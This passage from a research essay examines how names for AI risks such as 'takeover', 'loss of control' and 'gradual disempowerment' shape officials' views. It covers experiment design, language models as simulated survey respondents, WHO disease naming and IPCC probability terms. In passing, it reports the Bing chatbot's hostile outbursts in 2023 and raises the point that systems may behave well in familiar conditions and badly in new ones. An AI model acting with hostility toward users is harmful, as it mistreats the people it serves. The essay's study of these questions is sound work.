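Officials are much harder to recruit. With 129 legislators, the number Jacobson and colleagues surveyed, researchers could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 points between two names, several times what a single word is likely to cause. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes 770 people, and at that survey's response rate of 2 percent, researchers would have to invite 38,500. Local politicians are more numerous, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes surveys of 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, each large enough to detect a gap of about 12 points.

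Pooling results from several legislatures would make the estimates more precise, provided they all used the same questions. Researchers should randomise the labels within each legislature so that a difference between Ohio and Denmark, for example, is not mistaken for a difference between labels. They would also need to norm every translation. The pooled average could still hide a label that has opposite effects in two countries, and each country's own result would be too imprecise to reveal it.

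Legislative staff are easier to reach than politicians and often read a document first. But aides in the same office talk to one another, so researchers should show everyone in an office the same label. They also tend to give similar answers, so each extra aide adds less information. If three aides per office took part and their answers had a correlation of 0.2, the study would need 40 percent more people, or about 540 per group instead of 385.

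Researchers can also learn more from a few legislators by observing each of them several times, as in Adam Zelizer's briefing experiment, described by the Niskanen Center. That method works less well for testing labels, because a legislator who has heard "takeover" in one briefing will remember it in the next.

An email experiment can reach far more offices than a survey because no office has to agree to take part. Researchers could repeat the method of Schiff and Schiff with one email and two subject lines. The email must be accurate under both, so "gradual loss of control" and "gradual disempowerment" would be a fairer pair than "takeover" and "gradual disempowerment". The email could link to separate fact sheets on taxes, human oversight and safety tests, and researchers could use the clicks to see which remedies interested each office. With 7,300 offices, the experiment could detect a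 change of just under 2 percentage points in the share of offices that open a link, if 7 percent would otherwise open it. Researchers should count clicks as a share of all the offices they emailed, because the subject line may affect who opens the email.

An email also gives a more realistic estimate of how many people a label reaches. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. Information changed people's attitudes in the surveys, but the announcements had a detectable effect only among people exposed to them. If a label sways 5 percent of the officials who see it and only a fifth of officials see it, it sways 1 percent of all officials.

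Tabletop exercises, in which officials act out a crisis together, come closest to how governments decide. Researchers could give each group a briefing that uses one of the labels, then record whom the group consults first, what information it requests and which remedy it chooses. Discussion might not remove the label's effect. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes three foreign-policy experiments in which neither discussion among equals nor advice to a leader significantly weakened people's biases. It also cites a study in which groups revised their judgements less than individuals did when new information arrived.

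In a tabletop exercise, each group makes one decision, however many people are in it. If 240 officials at 40 tables test two labels, there are 20 decisions per label, which is only enough to detect a gap of about 40 percentage points or more. Tabletop exercises are therefore better for learning how a label influences a discussion than for measuring how often it changes the outcome.

### Language models as respondents

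Researchers may want to use a language model instead of people, because it can answer thousands of surveys in the time it takes to recruit one legislator. The best evidence for this comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Those experiments had measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies published after the model's training data ended, and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of human participants. But the model systematically overestimated their size.

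That is a serious fault for research on labels, where the main question is whether the effect is 0, 5 or 15 points. Other studies have found similar limits. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects on people's beliefs, but the sizes differed from model to model. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was weak at predicting the results of field experiments and whether an effect differs between groups, such as men and women. Both weaknesses would matter for a study of officials at work.

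Newer models predict survey results better, but they still replace very few respondents. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how many randomly chosen people would predict a survey result as accurately as a model does. They tested 16 models, including some of the latest, on polls conducted after the models were trained. The best model was as accurate as 49 people. On a question that divides people evenly, its typical error would be about 7 percentage points, which is more than the likely effect of a label. Adding the model to a group of 1,560 real people would be like recruiting 49 more, an increase of 3 percent.

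Using several models hardly helps because they make the same mistakes. On the new polls, all 16 models together were only as informative as 50 respondents. On older surveys, when the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time. If two models agree that the label "takeover" makes people pessimistic, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one model's answer.

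If a model is wrong by the same amount about two names, the error cancels out when researchers subtract one prediction from the other. Suppose 45 percent of real people favour takeover remedies after reading "takeover", and a model predicts 50 percent for that name and 47 percent for "loss of control". Researchers can subtract the model's 3-point difference from the real 45 percent to estimate 42 percent for "loss of control". Bang and colleagues found that this kind of correction can make a model much more valuable. It could help researchers decide whether a fourth name is worth testing.

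The correction works only if the model predicts differences well, and a model that gives realistic answers may not. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three models matched individual answers about as closely as simple statistical methods did, but their errors in estimating the experiment's effects were twice as large, at about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate. The models were small and are now old, so current models may make smaller errors.

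Li and Ji also found that the models overstated the link between attitudes and behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people, but between 0.39 and 0.75 among simulated people, depending on the prompt. A model with this bias may also overstate how much concern and perceived feasibility rise together, and would then fail to reproduce a result like the invented one, where they moved in opposite directions.

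Models are more useful for preparing an experiment. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) published GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before residents of the Baltimore area answered them. The model was fairly good at ranking the questions by their average answer (a correlation of 0.71), so researchers could use it to spot questions to which nearly everyone will answer "very concerned". It did not reliably predict which questions would produce the most varied answers. It was almost useless at ranking the questions by how much conservatives and liberals differed, though those differences were so small that two halves of the human sample did not agree well on them either.

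Simulated groups could help researchers choose scenarios for tabletop exercises. In Zhu and colleagues' study, groups simulated with GPT-4o responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. But researchers should shuffle the answer options in any simulation, because *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that models' answers depend on the order and labels of the options.

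Using a language model to simulate policymakers probably works worst for studying the false inferences they draw from a label. The model was trained on arguments about AI takeover, and perhaps on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it may interpret a label as intended when a newly elected legislator would not. Prompting it to answer as someone unfamiliar with the label produces a guess about the legislator's mistakes, and specialists already make such guesses badly.

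Researchers can use a model's predictions to make estimates from human data more precise, and *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes this method in detail. They could also follow Bafna and colleagues by preregistering a model's predictions for all ten groups. This would take little effort, and comparing the predictions with the human results would show whether models can predict the effects of AI labels well enough to choose the next names to test.

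## Choosing, defining and replacing a label

Tests may show that one label informs people better while another makes them readier to act. Suppose two groups of officials read the same account of gradual disempowerment under different titles. Those who see the title "AI takeover" are more willing to spend money on the problem, but more of them believe that it will arrive as an attack. Whoever chooses the title has to decide whether accurate understanding or willingness to act matters more.

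### Accuracy or effect

The best argument for accuracy is that people act on what a name suggests. *Why avoid naming diseases after animals?* recounts how frightened people in Brazil poisoned, attacked and killed monkeys when news of monkeypox spread in 2022. Scientists had named the virus after the captive monkeys in which they found it in 1958, but monkeys were not spreading the outbreak. The name helped prompt violence that protected nobody. An official who expects an AI attack could likewise spend years on shutdown drills while companies and ministries hand over more and more decisions to AI.

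Accurate labels are also better in the long term. Changing one word probably shifts the opinions of no more than about 8 people in 100, and framing effects tend to fade, whereas a mistaken belief can end up in a law that lasts for decades. A misleading label may also reduce trust. An official who funds a defence against a takeover, then learns that the campaigners expected nothing of the kind, may ignore their next warning. Nobody has measured this loss of trust for AI labels.

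The best argument for choosing a label by its effect is that an accurate label prevents no harm if nobody acts on it. Most of the American legislators' offices that received an email about AI probably never went beyond the message, so the title may be all that many officials see. A briefing can correct an official's wrong idea, but only if the official asks for one. Every short name also misleads somebody, so a campaign cannot wait for a perfect one.

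The two sides disagree about how often someone corrects a mistake before the decision, and about how much damage the wrong remedy does. An invented example shows why the damage matters. With label A, 60 of 100 officials act, of whom 36 choose a remedy that fits the problem and 24 choose one that doesn't. With label B, only 30 act, of whom 27 choose well and 3 badly. Label A therefore adds 9 good decisions and 21 bad ones. It is the better choice only if the harm from a bad decision is less than 9/21, or about 43 percent, of the benefit from a good one. Label A is therefore better if the wrong remedy merely wastes a little money, but label B is better if it makes the problem worse.

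People who have to choose a label will rarely have such figures. A simpler rule has two steps:

1. Rule out any label that leads more than a fifth of newcomers to a false inference that would change a decision.
2. Among the labels that remain, choose the one that gets the most people to pick a remedy that fits the proponents' account and to think it could work.

The limit of a fifth is arbitrary. It should be lower when the wrong remedy is dangerous, and researchers should set it before they see any answers. Applying the limit requires a survey because twenty interviews are too few. If four of the twenty people are mistaken, the true share could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. With 400 people, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The second step deliberately leaves out alarm because an alarmed official may do the wrong thing or nothing.

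### How the WHO names diseases

In May 2015, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked scientists, governments and journalists to follow its rules for naming new human diseases. WHO (2015) recommends plain terms for the symptoms, such as "respiratory disease", along with the name of the pathogen if scientists know it. Names should include details such as severity or season only when the evidence for them is robust. WHO advises against using places, people's names, animals, occupations, and words that cause undue fear, such as "unknown", "fatal" and "epidemic". It listed "monkey pox" as a name to avoid seven years before people in Brazil attacked monkeys over the disease.

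The WHO rejects some accurate words in disease names because of their effect, including "fatal", which may be true of a disease. "Rogue AI" would probably break its rule about fear, but "gradual disempowerment" would not.

The WHO's guidelines on naming diseases were meant to protect communities, trade and animals from the harm a name can do, whereas campaigners on AI usually want governments to notice a problem. A dull name matters less for a disease than for an AI risk, because patients and doctors will notice the disease whatever it is called. A 2015 blog post on the New England Journal of Medicine's website mentions the dullness in its title, *WHO Guidelines on Naming Diseases Are Well-Meaning, Sensible — But Kind of Boring*.

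The rules cover only diseases with no common name yet, because established names are hard to change. The WHO made an exception for monkeypox after people used the name in racist and stigmatising ways. WHO (2022) recommended "mpox" after consulting experts, governments and the public. It considered how easy the new name was to say, whether it would work in other languages, and whether researchers could still find older work. Both names were to stay in use for a year, to limit confusion during a global outbreak and to give the WHO time to update its publications and the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list doctors and insurers use for their records. "Monkeypox" stayed in that list as a search term.

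The change is still incomplete four years later. NPR's *In 2022, the name 'monkeypox' was nixed* (2025) reports that the American government adopted "mpox" in 2022 but had returned to "monkeypox" by August 2025 without explaining why. Hughes (2026), in *Monkeypox Virus Surveillance*, a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses the old name for the disease but cites a WHO page on "global mpox trends". The name of the virus is a separate problem. Fearns, Griffiths and colleagues (2026), in *Mpox virus nomenclature*, explain that the WHO names diseases and an international committee names virus species, but nobody has authority over a virus's common name. Virologists use both "monkeypox virus" and "mpox virus", and the committee is still considering a new species name.

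It is also unclear how much good the change did. Boghuma Titanji, a doctor who received racist messages about monkeypox, told NPR that the new name removed a distraction and returned attention to the disease. Her account is useful, but *Does the name of a disease matter?* notes that there is still little research on how renaming a disease affects public perception. Hulland, Charpignon and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of communication, advocacy, and information accuracy*, used Google search data to find out which countries adopted "mpox", but such data cannot show whether people stopped believing what the old name implied.

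The WHO is formally responsible for disease names, yet it could not hold one large government to a new name. AI has no equivalent body, so a group of AI researchers should not expect to replace "loss of control" in European rules and American bills within a year.

### Fixed words for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, kept everyday words and gave them exact meanings. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out this scale:

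| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, describes how good and how consistent the evidence is. The note tells authors not to treat confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. Readers need the same warning about the "weakly plausible" rating for loss of control from AI.

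*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of the IPCC's probability words, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public in 17 languages. People read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One randomly chosen group read the sentences as published and had the IPCC's table of meanings. The other group saw the numbers next to the words every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

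In every sample, people took the probability terms to mean something closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. They read "very likely" as less likely than intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. Putting the numbers beside the words brought people's answers closer to the intended meanings, helped them tell the terms apart, and made answers in different languages more alike. The group that saw the words without numbers beside them also had the definitions, so much of the benefit came from where the definitions appeared. A glossary at the back of an AI report may therefore do little to help someone who reads "loss of control" on the first page.

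Budescu also proposes changing the definitions to fit the way people already talk. His team derived new ranges from Americans' everyday use of four of the terms and tested them on British and Australian answers. About 40 percent of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. Some of that gain arises because the IPCC's range for "very likely" is narrow, and a wider range includes more answers. Most answers still fell outside the new ranges, so even a definition based on ordinary usage should appear next to the word.

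Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that IPCC authors disagreed about the findings. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider them carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and none had "raised any serious objection". The experiment did test the public and not policymakers, but people who misread a familiar word usually don't know it, so they have no reason to object. Asking those policymakers what percentage they thought "likely" meant would have been a better test.

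*Confident, likely, or both?* reports that the IPCC has not updated its system since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. The IPCC's *Background material*, written for a workshop in February 2026, still cites the 2010 note. Official definitions of AI terms may be just as hard to change, which is a good reason to test them on readers before a treaty or law adopts them.

### Replace, define or describe

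Someone who finds that a label misleads people can replace it, keep it and attach a definition, or describe the problem without naming it.

| Response | Familiarity | Confusion during the change | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the label | Lost until people learn the new name | High, with two names in use for years | A chance to choose a word that works in several languages |
| Keep it and attach a definition | Kept | Low | Translators can check the name against the definition |
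| Describe the problem without a name | None to lose or gain | Low, but documents become harder to find | Easiest, if the words are ordinary |

Replacement works best early, while few people know the old name. People tend to worry less about a problem they don't recognise, so a new name starts with the same disadvantage that "climate justice" had. Anyone who replaces a label could, like the WHO, use both names for a fixed period and keep the old one searchable. Otherwise, an official who looks up the new name may miss ten years of earlier work. A new name that resembles the old one, as "mpox" does, is probably easier to learn.

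Some misleading names are not worth replacing. Daniel Bausch, an infectious disease expert, told NPR that Ebola and Marburg, which are named after a river and a city, would also need new names under the WHO's rules. He saw little interest in renaming them because it would cause confusion.

Attaching a definition to a label avoids this confusion, but headlines and agendas, where an undefined label probably has the most influence, rarely have room for one. The definition can also be misleading, as is the FrameWorks Institute's account of AI as pattern-finding.

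A plain description, such as "people losing influence as AI replaces them", avoids both problems while people use it, but they usually don't use it for long. WHO warns that people outside science often give diseases their common names, which then spread online and become hard to change. If researchers don't name an AI pathway, a headline writer probably will.

Translation can change what a carefully chosen label implies. The nearest German word to "disempowerment", *Entmachtung*, usually refers to someone removing a ruler from power, so it suggests a culprit that the English word leaves out. Even official translations of ordinary words can go wrong. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations departed much further from the IPCC's intended probabilities than British readers' did. Numbers are easier to translate, and although few AI pathways come with a reliable probability,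 a briefing can often give a date, a number of years or a share of jobs.

### Trying the rule on "gradual disempowerment"

On its own, the label "gradual disempowerment" may well fail the first step of the rule. Newcomers might infer that the process will take generations and that people can turn back at any stage. Both beliefs contradict Kulveit and colleagues' account, and either could persuade a minister to wait. If a survey found that more than a fifth of newcomers held one of these beliefs, the rule would exclude using the label alone.

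The obvious replacements also have problems. "Gradual loss of control" keeps the word "gradual", which suggests a long wait, and may also lead readers to infer, wrongly, that an operator can regain control. "AI disempowerment" drops "gradual", but it could equally describe a takeover, which would also leave people without power. "Slow AI takeover" leads people to look for someone seizing power.

A definition looks more promising: "Gradual disempowerment means people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them, possibly within years and eventually for good." The last seven words address both mistakes. If the label passes the survey with this definition attached, the second step is to compare the remedies people choose when given the label with those they choose when given the plain description.

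This trial also shows a weakness in the rule. A label can pass with its definition but fail without it, and a briefing's author cannot stop a newspaper from quoting only the label. Researchers should therefore test the label both with and without its definition. If it fails without the definition, a briefing can still use the two together, but the briefing's title should be a plain description.

### New words and old assumptions

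*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that the words companies and regulators borrow from psychology, such as "learning", "memory" and "trust", carry assumptions about a continuous being with a body and a life history. The paper distinguishes these assumptions from the concepts people build on them and from the words themselves. It argues that an organisation that changes only the words will make the same mistakes in new language, because the assumptions remain.

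Lasser-Chere and colleagues illustrate this with Microsoft's response to the hostile outbursts of its Bing chatbot in 2023. The company wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused", and it limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues suggest that describing the problem as a statistical drift in the model's output would have made other remedies easier to see, such as software that detects the drift. They admit that they cannot show this, and that limiting conversation length makes sense under either description. Their argument is conceptual, and no experiment supports it yet.

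They also offer six questions for checking a policy document. One is whether the document treats an AI system's consistent past behaviour as a reason to give the system more freedom. This question is useful whatever vocabulary the document uses, because a system can behave well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones. Their replacement terms are less useful to a policymaker, because a minister would need "structurally ungrounded compliance" explained before the term could correct any mistake.

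The argument fits some AI labels better than others. An official who has learned from films that the danger is one hostile machine will probably picture the same machine under "loss of control" or any other name. In the dispute over "slow takeoff", the proposed replacement, "soft", already had the meaning its supporters wanted to avoid. But sometimes the word itself is the problem, and someone who first hears of monkeypox as "mpox" has no reason to blame monkeys.

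The neutral code in the proposed label experiment could help separate these cases. If people read a description of gradual disempowerment under the title "Pathway A" and still expect a sudden attack, the word "takeover" cannot have caused their mistake. Replacing that label would not help, so the description needs a sentence that corrects the belief. If only the people who see "takeover" make the mistake, a different label should help.

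### A vocabulary for everyone

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) calls for "harmonized terminology" so that people in AI security can communicate effectively. The agenda draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Shared terminology is not among its ten most important priorities, which begin with a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems.

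That ranking may understate their value. Sharing information about incidents ranked second, and it depends on people counting the same things. If one company reports every disobeyed instruction as a loss of control and another reports only systems that nobody can stop, their combined total is meaningless. A shared definition would fix this even if it changed nobody's opinions.

Specialists may agree on a term that other people don't understand, as the IPCC's experience shows. Agreement on a term can even hide disagreement about its meaning. Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe terms that several groups use together, each wrongly believing that the others mean the same thing. "Loss of control" can be such a term when an AI researcher talks to a nuclear regulator.

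One solution is to give specialists codes and keep the familiar name for everyone else. WHO says its experts replaced the monkeypox virus variant names "Congo Basin" and "West African" with "Clade I" and "Clade II". AI agencies could number the rival definitions of loss of control in the same way and require every incident report to state which one it uses.
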